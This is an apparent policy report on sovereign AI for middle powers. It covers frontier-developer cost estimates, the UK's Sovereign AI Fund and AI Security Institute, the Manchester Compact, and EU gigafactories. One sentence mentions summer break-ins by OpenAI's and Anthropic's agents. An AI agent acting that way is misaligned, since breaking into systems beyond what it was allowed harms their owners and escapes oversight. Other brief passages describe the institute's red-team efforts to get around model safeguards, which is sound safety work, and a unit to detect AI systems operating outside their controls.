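Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service. A middle-power developer would be such a competitor. Leicht's $3 billion comes to about $1 million per employee over 18 months, which is a generous budget, but Anthropic is one of the main suppliers and does not want to sell for this purpose. Workarounds may not help much. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, said in South China Morning Post's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs create new hurdles* that Chinese developers, who had long evaded Anthropic's ban on use in China, might find it "nearly impossible" to use the new model to speed up their own work.

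Leicht hopes OpenAI would sell access instead, perhaps because the company doubts the project will succeed. The project could also offer to run an American lab's agents on its own chips, or start with Chinese open-weight models and accept slower progress. It would no longer need foreign agents once it had good ones of its own, but it would need the most help at the start, when it had the least to offer in return.

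Finally, the project would need customers. Leicht thinks a model is useful as a frontier model for about three months, after which the developer needs a better one. Anthropic can put its revenue towards the next model, and that revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The $500 billion covers only four years. Governments in the coalition would be the first customers, and they might have to push domestic companies to buy the model too. If it were worse than American models, those companies would become less competitive.

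In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht compares the project to an aircraft carrier, which no one expects to make a profit. The comparison helps justify the initial cost, but a carrier lasts decades, while a frontier model needs replacing within months. Brookings suggests that governments commit in advance to buying AI systems, as they did with early Airbus orders. Developers could borrow against those orders, and the money would come from existing government budgets. Brookings proposes this for industrial AI, but it would also help a frontier developer.

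### A coalition with something to threaten

Leicht proposes a coalition of democracies to share the cost and withstand American pressure. Ideally it would include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to stay out at first because they still hope for good terms from Washington. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting a full vote.

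The United States could break up the coalition by offering one member a better deal, such as large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. To make leaving expensive, members would pay most of their contribution upfront and lose it if they withdrew. They would jointly own the company, much as European governments owned Airbus, and could sell some of their shares if it succeeded.

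The company would copy the structure of an American lab. Its founders would control the research, and its offices would be in several cities, partly so that no one country could shut it down. Each government would appoint a "czar", a senior politician or official with a technically skilled team, to pass requests between the researchers and the government. This is meant to stop different ministries from giving the engineers conflicting orders. Parliaments would also have to provide enormous sums without taking part in daily decisions, which few of them are used to doing.

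The coalition would protect its chip supply with what Leicht calls a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, members would restrict supplies that the American chip industry needs, such as ASML's machines. Nvidia would lose sales and, Leicht hopes, lobby the US government to back down. The demand is modest, since the United States would only have to let an American company keep selling its products. Washington might agree if it thought the project would fail anyway.

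The shield might well fail. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need comes mainly from South Korea, one of the countries that Leicht doubts would join. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, argues that ASML has given Europe almost no leverage so far and has attracted more American pressure, because Washington can retaliate through defence, finance and trade. In November, EU ministers refused to discuss a response to an American bill against ASML, which supports this view. Leicht himself calls the shield "a highly risky bet". It would also use up leverage that could otherwise help members get access to American models.

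### The Oxford blueprint

In a November 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a joint developer that sounds much more affordable. They call its potential members "bridge powers", meaning countries with substantial AI talent, data and compute that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They do not list the members or give a total budget. They project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion.

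Leicht's budget for chips and data centres is 13 to 15 times the projected cost of that 2028 cluster. Much of the difference comes from what each figure includes. The blueprint gives the price of one training run and one cluster, and notes that a leading lab may pay for several of each in a year. Leicht tries to count all the compute a developer needs over four years, including failed experiments, further training after the main run, and the coding agents its researchers use.

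The blueprint's projections also look too low. They extrapolate from past growth rates and put the cost of the leading cluster in 2026 at $5.7 billion. Renting compute from SpaceX costs Anthropic $15 billion a year, more than twice as much, and Anthropic doesn't own the equipment. The paper warns that its figures have significant limitations and cites much higher forecasts, including one that clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

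Its claim that the project is feasible rests partly on pooling public computers. These include five European "gigafactories" that it expects by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. Together they would have at least 500,000, about a sixth of Leicht's 3 million. Brookings now expects the first gigafactory to open around mid-2028. The paper accepts that staying at the frontier would probably take much more investment. It mentions only in a note its assumption that members can keep buying American chips, but Leicht treats this access as the hardest part of the plan.

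The blueprint is stronger on how members could share the work. They could contribute money, compute, data or staff and receive proportionate rights to the models. Researchers would work together at a few core sites, while smaller computing centres elsewhere handled separate tasks. Most training data is already public, but paying experts to label and correct examples is expensive, so members would share that cost. According to the paper, some researchers would also prefer a project with public oversight and a commitment to safety. Leicht relies much more on pay to attract researchers, and the two approaches could be combined.

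### Could better methods lower the bill?

Critics of large budgets often cite Chinese models such as DeepSeek R1, which reportedly cost only a few million dollars to train. Leicht replies that such figures cover the final training run but omit most of the other compute a developer uses. Abecassis and colleagues argue more carefully that future progress in areas such as reasoning may need new methods as well as more chips.

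Even so, more efficient methods may not help a small developer catch the leader. If a lab's progress depends on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need methods ten times as efficient to keep up. If the leader then learned those methods, from a published paper or from someone who changed jobs, it would be ten times ahead again. The project would have to keep its discovery secret while relying on the people it hires to bring secrets from other labs.

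A cheaper project has a better chance if extra compute stops helping much, because the leader would then gain little from its larger budget. The big technology companies do not seem to expect this. According to Fitzgerald, the four largest spenders raised their combined spending plans for 2026 from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October.

A completely different approach to AI could also change the cost of building a frontier developer. Leicht names two labs looking for one: LawZero, founded by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the Oxford blueprint, and AMI, founded by the French researcher Yann LeCun. He thinks these efforts are worth making but unlikely to succeed, and that a rich lab would probably find a better approach first. The last point is less certain, because a lab that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on one method has reasons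 to keep improving it and might be slow to take an alternative seriously. Still, a government that needs reliable access by a certain date can't base its plans on a discovery that may never happen.

Middle powers could also aim for something narrower. guywj thinks there is a good chance that AI will split into specialised models and hardware, in which case spending heavily on general models could be a costly mistake. Brookings recommends AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other settings where buyers may care more about security and legal control than about price. It expects even this narrower plan to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and admits that the most plausible European and national sources can provide only tens of billions. But the spending would also cover energy, chip production and the use of AI in industry, so parts of the plan could succeed even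 if others failed.

### Is a smaller project worth having?

Leicht argues that a government should either fully fund an attempt to reach the frontier or not try. If American models remain available, importing them is cheaper, and if Washington restricts the best ones, a weaker domestic model would not replace them. He doesn't object to ordinary support for domestic AI companies, as long as governments don't mistake it for sovereignty.

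Abecassis and colleagues say that their project is "not all-or-nothing". Even if it failed to produce a frontier model, it could bring researchers home, create useful datasets and give governments staff who understand advanced models. If AI progress slowed, the data centres would still be useful. But they agree with Leicht that only a competitive frontier model would free members from the choice between dependence and weakness. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the other benefits justify the cost. Those benefits might justify a few billion dollars, but a government that wanted only them could fund universities and public computing without promising a frontier model.

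The size of Leicht's estimate may discourage governments from trying anything. guywj calls the essay the best thing written on sovereign AI but fears that it will become "a case for doing nothing". On financing, Brookings similarly warns that legal and political obstacles should not become an "alibi for paralysis". guywj's fear is not quite fair to Leicht, who recommends that middle powers offer data centres to American labs in return for guaranteed access to their models. Leicht's preference for these deals gives him a reason to stress how expensive it is to build a frontier developer, but the spending of American labs suggests that he has not exaggerated the largest cost in his estimate.

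guywj proposes that middle powers first form a coalition to bargain for access to American models, using their combined strengths in chip machinery, memory, energy and industrial data. If that worked, they would save $500 billion. If it failed because members made separate deals with Washington, they would have learned before spending that money that the larger project would probably have failed too. The main drawback is delay. If the coalition held together but spent a year bargaining without success, building a frontier developer afterwards would cost at least $200 billion more, by Leicht's rule of $100 billion for every six months of delay.

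## What has the UK's plan to be an "AI maker" delivered?

The UK has tried to gain a stake in frontier AI for far less than a frontier developer would cost. The government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, makes 50 recommendations for turning the country into "an AI maker, not an AI taker". By December 2026 the government had a new supercomputer, five zones for data centres and a fund with investments in more than a dozen companies. None of these lets the government influence how developers build frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, which tests those models, has had more effect on them, but it depends on the developers' consent.

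### Why own AI companies?

Clifford expects AI to be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029 if progress continues at the pace of the previous five years. The people and countries that decide how AI systems work, and what values they reflect, would then have great influence over everyone else. He therefore wants Britain to have "national champions at critical layers of the AI stack", which runs from chips and data centres to models and applications. These companies would bring in income and give Britain influence over the values, safety and governance of future AI. He doubts that private investors alone would fund a challenger to the leading labs, so he wants the government to be as active as Japan's industry ministry or Singapore's Economic Development Board were in the 1960s.

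He calls this an asymmetric bet. If AI progress slows, Britain will still have useful data centres and skilled people. If progress continues and Britain has no stake in it, people abroad will make all the important decisions.

A government that owns part of a successful company gets part of the profits. Gaining influence over AI's values takes several more steps, which Clifford does not spell out. The company has to reach the frontier or sell something that frontier developers cannot easily replace. Most of the plan's support is for this step, including investment, compute, public data, help with recruiting abroad and government contracts.

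The company also has to stay under British control. Clifford lists DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", although Google owns it. A 2021 law lets ministers block foreign takeovers in sensitive sectors, including AI, but the plan does not discuss when they should use it.

Even if the company stays British, the government needs some right to affect its decisions. For example, the government holds a special share in the engine maker Rolls-Royce that protects the company from foreign control. Clifford says only that the state should get "influence" in exchange for its support. The UK government's response (2025) to the plan lists several kinds of help that a new unit would give national champions, but no conditions on that help.

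Finally, developers elsewhere have to change what they do. If ministers persuaded a British lab to test its models for an extra month, OpenAI could ignore this unless customers preferred the better-tested model or a law required every lab to do the same. National champions alone would not change what foreign developers do. The plan's support for the AI Security Institute, which Clifford calls a growing source of international influence, comes closest to doing so.

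### Compute and data centres

In January 2026, a year after the original plan, the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. This is the government's own count, and completing some of the actions, such as publishing a strategy or setting up a unit, is weak evidence of results.

| Promise in January 2025 | Progress by December 2026 |
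|---|---|
| Expand public AI compute at least twentyfold by 2030 | New supercomputer in Bristol; £2 billion committed |
| Create AI Growth Zones | Five designated by January 2026 |
| Set up a Sovereign AI unit | Fund of £500 million, since increased; about fourteen companies backed |
| Keep funding the AI Security Institute | £240 million in 2025 and another £120 million in 2026 |
| Consult on a law for the most powerful models | No bill |

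The Bristol supercomputer, Isambard-AI, opened in July 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. If Isambard-AI is the baseline, a twentyfold expansion would give Britain the equivalent of about 109,000 such chips by 2030. That is roughly as many as one of the EU's planned gigafactories would have, and less than 4% of the 3 million newer chips in Leicht's estimate for a frontier developer.

Under the target, public compute would also grow more slowly than the frontier. Clifford assumes that AI's compute requirements will keep growing fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years, so public compute that grew twentyfold would fall behind by a factor of about fifty. Meeting the target would take only about two and a half times the spending, because Clifford expects each pound spent on chips to buy eight times as much computing power by 2030. The plan is sensible for a national research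 facility, but it will not provide enough compute to train a frontier model.

Private companies building data centres in the Growth Zones get faster planning approval and better access to electricity. The progress report credits the five zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Much of this must still be promised rather than delivered, because the same report lists taking the zones "from designation to delivery" as work to be done. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a British data centre takes 34 months, so a site approved in January 2026 would open in late 2028.

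Clifford expects compute that the state owns or allocates to be the smallest part of Britain's supply. Private companies will own most of the rest and decide who uses it, so the zones alone do not secure access. Under the government's plan for the first zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, a private partner would build a 100-megawatt data centre, later growing to 500 megawatts, and the project would test ways of reserving some capacity for the public sector. If every zone had to reserve capacity this way, the government could count on having chips in a crisis, but not on having a frontier model to run on them.

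### What the Sovereign AI Unit has bought

In its first year the unit gave researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers and put £8 million into a dataset for drug discovery. It began its main work in April 2026, when the technology secretary launched its Sovereign AI Fund (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). The fund offers start-ups investments of about £1 million to £10 million, free compute and fast visas. It invests on market terms, and the Bennett School (2026), a public-policy school at Cambridge, likens it to a venture capital firm.

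Its first equity investment was in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, according to a later UK government plan for the technology sector. The Datatech Times' *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (2026) gives the total in mid-September. Three announcements in November bring it to about fourteen:

- Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026)
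- Fractile, which develops AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)
- Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026)

The Agon deal shows how little control such investments are likely to buy. The Fund and another public investor joined a $70 million funding round that valued the company at $450 million. If that valuation includes the new money, the round's investors together got about 16% of the company. The government has not said how much it paid, but £10 million (about $13 million at $1.30 to the pound) would buy about 3%. The government may have more influence as a customer, because a defence company needs military contracts. The UK government's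 *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes a competition that the unit is also using to support start-ups through public purchasing.

The Fund has also invested in Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind. Bennett School says this builds on a British strength in AI for medicine. The investment may well create jobs and new drugs, but Google's parent company founded Isomorphic, so it does little to make Britain less dependent on American owners.

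The Fund's compute offer is generous for a start-up but small by frontier standards. A company can get up to a million GPU hours, enough to run 114 chips for a year, while training a model that reaches the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk takes about seven million hours on Nvidia H100s. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the Fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours in three months. Meeting all those requests would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months. Demand this high suggests a real shortage, even though free compute will always attract applicants.

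At the same exchange rate, £500 million is $650 million, or 0.13% of Leicht's $500 billion estimate. The October 2026 Budget increased the Fund by £60 million according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), or by £140 million according to the Cabinet Office's announcement about Agon. With the larger increase, the Fund would have about $830 million, or 0.17% of the estimate. That would pay for about 20 days of the compute that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Adding the £2 billion for public compute brings the total to about 0.7% of the estimate.

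On its website, however, the Fund asks for new kinds of models that "don't require hyperscaler budgets" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies), and it is not trying to build a rival to OpenAI. Its best chance of gaining influence is probably through companies that supply frontier developers. If Fractile's chips became hard to replace, for example, Britain would have something those developers needed. Most start-ups never get that far, and foreign companies often try to buy the ones that do.

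Clifford wanted the unit to make "concentrated bets" on strategically important research, but £500 million would fund 50 companies at £10 million each, which looks more like an ordinary venture portfolio. *UK needs clearer vision on AI sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam programme, made a related criticism before the Fund launched, calling for the government to organise procurement, competition policy and international partnerships around a shared vision. The investments so far, in medicines, chips and defence, could each be worthwhile, but it is hard to see which kind of influence over frontier AI they are meant to produce together.

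### Influence through testing

The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had more than 100 researchers by January 2026 and had tested 30 frontier models. Some of its staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers give the institute access to their models, often before release, and its researchers check whether a model can help with tasks such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons. They also try to get around the model's safeguards. They report their findings to the developer, which decides how to respond.

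The main American developers have all given the institute early access to at least some models. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Google said in November 2025 that it had given the institute early access to Gemini 3.

No British law requires developers to give this access. It depends on promises that companies made at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and on later agreements that are not legally binding. A developer can therefore withhold a model, limit what the testers see or give them too little time. The arrangement was still voluntary in November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

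The institute's findings have led OpenAI and Anthropic to change the safeguards on their frontier models. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's protections against biological misuse, and that some of the reports led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards because of weaknesses the British and American institutes found. Such fixes can protect users in every country.

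There is no clear public example of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of the institute's findings. The fixes also suited the developers, which got free expert testing and avoided later embarrassment. A finding that would cost a company three months of sales would be a harder test of the institute's influence. The company could release the model anyway, and could stop sharing models with the institute if it criticised the company publicly. Clifford seems aware of this, since he says any regulation of frontier models should protect the trust the institute has built with developers.

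The European Commission's AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, which the British testers cannot, but it has fewer safety specialists. A developer could therefore refuse the British testers access more easily, but would find it harder to hide a weakness from them if they were let in.

The institute still looks like better value than the Fund for influencing frontier AI. It has received £360 million in the two funding rounds, against £560–640 million for the Fund, and it can point to changes in models that millions of people use. The government is also building on the institute's expertise. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. A new laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million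 in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies provide the full amount, the lab will depend on them for most of its resources.

### The bill that has not arrived

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In January 2025 the Labour government said it would consult on a law covering critical risks from the next generation of models and put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. It scheduled this for spring 2025. The progress report a year later mentioned neither the law nor the institute's legal status.

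In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

A short bill could make a large difference by requiring developers to give the institute access before release, setting a minimum time for testing and fining those that refuse. Britain's market is smaller than the EU's, so a developer would give up less by leaving. But Britain can also regulate work done on its territory, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have significant offices in London. A law could cover the development and internal use of models in those offices before a company sells anything, much as California's SB 53 covers internal use.

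The companies could respond by moving staff abroad, and ministers may not want to put off labs they are trying to attract. A purely British rule might also achieve little if developers trained and tested their models elsewhere, which is the best reason to seek international agreement first. But if the United States or China then refuses to agree, the British law is delayed too.

### The Manchester Compact

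Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. In September 2026 Burnham said he would use it to broker a global AI agreement, with Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the proposed agreement a name, the Manchester Compact, and set out four aims:

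- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Two months after Burnham proposed a G20 agreement, the AI Security Institute gave him a technical reason to treat it as urgent. Its leaders wrote to him on 29 November that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. They also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute will publish details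 of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The EU's rules already cover incident reports and outside evaluators, so the EU could accept much of the Compact without changing its law. The Compact would add most in countries without such rules, including Britain. Burnham is asking other governments to support independent checks that his own government does not yet require, which weakens his position. The proposal also does not specify who would choose the experts or what would happen to a developer that refused to work with them.

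The G20 works by consensus, so both the United States and China would have to accept the text. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, says Britain has a chance to lead but needs the support of both countries. Earlier, in March, a longer Chatham House (2026) report called international coordination "close to impossible" under current conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation. It advised governments to prepare for an AI-driven crisis that might make agreement possible. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer, and a November attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that Burnham thinks AI tools enabled, may have made governments more willing to talk. But neither seems large enough to change how Washington and Beijing see their rivalry.

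Britain could instead seek a smaller agreement among middle powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) says that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Without a framework of their own, they tend to join American ones. Brookings gives the example of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU.

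An agreement among middle powers could affect American and Chinese companies, even though it would not bind their governments. If Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all required the same safety test, a developer that refused would lose four markets. The AI Security Institute, which already chairs an international network on AI testing, is well placed to design the test. But each country would have to make the test a legal condition of sale, and Britain has put off its own AI law.

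## What does European AI sovereignty mean, and what is being built for it?

Sovereign AI is AI that a state can keep using and directing without another state's permission. By that standard, Europe does not have a sovereign frontier AI system. Even Mistral, the French company that politicians most often cite as Europe's answer to OpenAI, trains its models on American chips. Companies and officials use "sovereign" more loosely, usually for whichever part of the supply chain they control. The EU's largest project is a set of data centres called AI gigafactories, which has about €1 billion in firm EU funding but does not have any machines yet.

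### Five layers

An AI service needs chips, a data centre to house them, a cloud company that rents them out, a model and an application that people use. A country can control some of these layers and depend on foreigners for the rest.

Suppose a French hospital uses software from a Paris start-up to summarise patient records. The software runs in Microsoft's cloud and uses an open-weight Mistral model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. This combination is realistic, since Microsoft has sold Mistral's models through its cloud since 2024.

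| Layer | Supplier | What Europe controls | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Paris start-up | The code and the contract | Little |
| Model | Mistral | A copy that the hospital can keep and move | Little, until it needs a better model |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Data-protection and competition rules | A company that must obey American law |
| Data centre | Microsoft site near Paris | Taxes, inspections and planning rules | The owner's choice of customers |
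| Chips | Nvidia and TSMC | The chips already installed | American permission for replacements |

The hospital's software is sovereign at the top two layers. At the cloud layer, American authorities can still demand the records, even though they are stored in France. Chatham House points to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets those authorities demand data from American companies even when the data are stored abroad. The hospital could avoid this by moving the model to a French cloud company without Microsoft's consent, but it would still depend on American chips.

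Some of these dependencies can cause harm much sooner than others. A cloud company can suspend a customer within hours. If the US government stopped chip exports, the installed chips would keep working, and data centres replace them only every three to six years, according to an estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A hospital could manage for a while without new chips, but a developer that needs more of them for each new model would fall behind almost at once.

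Few governments aim to control every layer. South Korea is an exception. Chatham House reports that the country's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. In Europe, the French server maker Bull and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's German parent group, say they can deliver AI for Europe "entirely on its own terms". *Bull and Schwarz Digits plan a sovereign European AI and cloud stack* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to combine servers built in France with Schwarz's cloud, which would cover the cloud and data-centre layers. But a server built in France can still contain American processors, and no European company yet sells an AI chip that can replace Nvidia's for training large models.

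### Buy European, or buy the best?

EuroStack is a campaign to build European suppliers at every layer. In February 2025, a report by the economist Francesca Bria and colleagues for the Bertelsmann Foundation proposed spending about €300 billion over ten years to do this. The next month, nearly a hundred companies and associations, including Airbus and the French cloud company OVHcloud, asked the European Commission to adopt the idea. They wanted public bodies to buy more from European suppliers.

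The argument for guaranteed public orders is that customers choose American cloud companies because their services are better, and those companies then use the revenue to improve them further. A European competitor may have good engineers but never gets enough orders to catch up. Guaranteed orders would give it the revenue to invest. The EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

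This argument is strongest for cloud services, because European companies already sell usable alternatives, and weaker for frontier models. EuroStack's €300 billion comes to €30 billion a year across all layers, while Leicht's estimate for a frontier developer alone averages $125 billion a year. EuroStack could make it easier for Europe to keep hospitals and tax offices running in a dispute with Washington, but it isn't a plan to match OpenAI.

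In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht is sceptical of protecting European AI companies. He argues that a government that has backed a national champion will be tempted to create customers for it through procurement rules, tax breaks or burdens on foreign rivals. Businesses then have to use worse tools than their competitors abroad. His example is French civil servants who, he says, spend the first five minutes of every meeting trying to log into a domestic substitute for Zoom before giving up and phoning each other. He also thinks champions fail slowly, because a minister who has put a few hundred million euros into one, and hears that it is doing well, has a reason to wait another year before looking for alternatives.

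The harm depends on how much better the foreign tool is for the job. Consider a hypothetical company that spends €20 million a year on engineers, who would be 10% more productive with an American coding agent than with a European one. A rule that forced the company to buy European would cost it about €2 million a year. If it only needed software to sort invoices, and both products did that equally well, the rule would cost it nothing. A preference for European suppliers therefore makes more sense for routine work than for work where the best model gives an advantage.

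Leicht's argument also assumes that Europe can keep importing the best models. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that this may not always be possible. He accepts that a European developer some months behind the frontier could be useful as a shared fallback for allied countries, as long as supporting it did not hinder imports. So his main disagreement with EuroStack is over whether governments should push customers towards European products.

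The Commission takes a middle position. It wants European companies to run large data centres under European law, but accepts American chips and American customers in them. In October 2025, it also announced a Frontier AI Initiative, meant to bring European developers together and give competition winners free time on public supercomputers.

### What the EU has announced, committed and built

EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys public supercomputers, runs two programmes for AI computing. AI factories combine a supercomputer with support for researchers and start-ups. Gigafactories are much larger commercial data centres where the EU and national governments will buy computing time.

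The table counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The gigafactory figures are minimum totals for all seven planned sites.

| Programme | Public money announced | Firm commitment | Chips | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | €2.6 billion in total investment | Not given separately | About 24,000 in the largest machine | 19 sites at different stages; some supercomputers running |
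| Gigafactories, first phase | At least €2 billion | €1 billion from the EU; national governments must at least match it | 220,000 | No contracts and no machines |
| Gigafactories, expansion | About €8 billion | None | 600,000, including the first phase | Waiting for the EU's next long-term budget |
| Frontier AI Initiative | Part of about €1 billion for a wider AI strategy | Not given separately | Uses public supercomputers | Announced October 2025 |

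The AI factories are the only programme in the table that already has its own machines running. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) puts the total cost of the 19 sites, spread across 16 countries, at €2.6 billion. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the 24,000 H100-equivalents shown in the table, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). That is more than four times the number of chips in Britain's Isambard-AI, though the two machines' chips may not be exactly comparable.

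Each of the four medium gigafactories must open with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and later expand to 75,000. The three large ones start at 40,000 and expand to 100,000. EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion, which explains the programme's headline figure of €30 billion. About €20 billion of that would have to come from private investors.

Even the committed public money will be paid only once a site opens, as the EU and national governments buy computing time over five years. The companies must raise the money for construction themselves, although a guaranteed customer should make it easier to borrow. The EU's share cannot exceed 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European digital policy think tank Open Future, notes that the EU could have contributed directly to construction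 instead.

The plan has shrunk and been delayed since the Commission announced it in February 2025. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the Commission went from a €20 billion fund to about €5 billion. In December 2025 the Commission still planned five sites and expected to invite bids in January or February, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence 'gigafactories' reality*. It invited bids on 30 July 2026, with a deadline in November.

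The deadline then moved too. Bids for the large sites closed on 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027, because some governments needed more time to approve their share of the money. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that one group that has announced a bid includes the Finnish network company Nokia, the Swedish telecoms operator Telia and the British data-centre company Nscale.

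Winners must open their sites within 18 months of signing a contract. If the first winners sign in spring 2027, their sites could open as late as autumn 2028, and the medium sites would probably follow some months later. The expansion depends on a budget that starts in 2028 and that every member state must approve.

### How large would the gigafactories be?

Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That would be about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, based on Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. All seven gigafactories together would open with about 5% of Google's total and expand to about 14%.

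Google's compute will keep growing, and at 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI says chip sales have grown, it would reach about 67 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. The gigafactories' first phase would then equal about 0.3% of Google's compute, and the full expansion about 0.9%. This projection is rough, and bidders may install more chips than the minimum. Google also uses much of its compute for search, video and cloud customers.

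Comparing the gigafactories with a single site avoids that last problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025. By Nvidia's published speeds, each is about as fast as 2.5 H100s, so the site had the equivalent of roughly 250,000 H100s. That is more than the seven gigafactories must have in total when they open almost three years later.

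A gigafactory could still train a serious model. Running at 40% of top speed, 100,000 H100s would take about three months to reach 30 times the AI Act's training-compute threshold for systemic risk. But the developer would need the whole site. Public buyers will pay for only part of each gigafactory's capacity, which they will share among researchers, public bodies and small companies. The operator has to offer a single large block of capacity for training a big model, but only "on a best-efforts basis".

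Splitting the chips, equivalent to 600,000 H100s, among seven sites helps the Commission win support from more governments and puts computing power closer to more users. But a developer that wanted to train one very large model would be better off with all the chips in one place. The programme seems better suited to running existing models, adapting them and training medium-sized ones than to training frontier models.

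### How sovereign would they be?

The tender's requirements are strictest for data centres and weakest for chips. The lead company must be under EU control, staff inside the EU must run the core systems, and operating data must stay in the EU. Bidders should have a plan to switch to European-controlled cloud and AI software within four years of opening, possibly as late as 2032. European chips are optional. The Commission has signed letters of intent on supply with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to european.cloud (2026).

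The sovereignty conditions also have an exception for large customers. American cloud companies may rent part of a gigafactory to run their own services, which the conditions might not cover. Open Future sees a contradiction here, because the customers big enough to make a gigafactory profitable probably include the companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of Europe's new data-centre capacity, because their long contracts let the owners recover their investment faster.

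The exception leaves some European control. The operator must screen users across the whole site, including those who come through an American cloud company, and a public body must approve foreign customers who raise security concerns. European ownership also gives governments more influence over who gets the capacity when a contract ends. But if Microsoft rented 60% of a site for ten years, European start-ups would have to share the other 40%, even if the site were entirely European-owned.

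### Why construction takes so long

In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' data-centre model, how soon the chips start running ("time to power") affects a site's value more than energy prices or tax do. The table shows how much of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value a 100-megawatt American site would lose if only one factor changed.

| Change | Value lost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | 877 |
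| Delay of one year | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Delay of six months | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | 172 |
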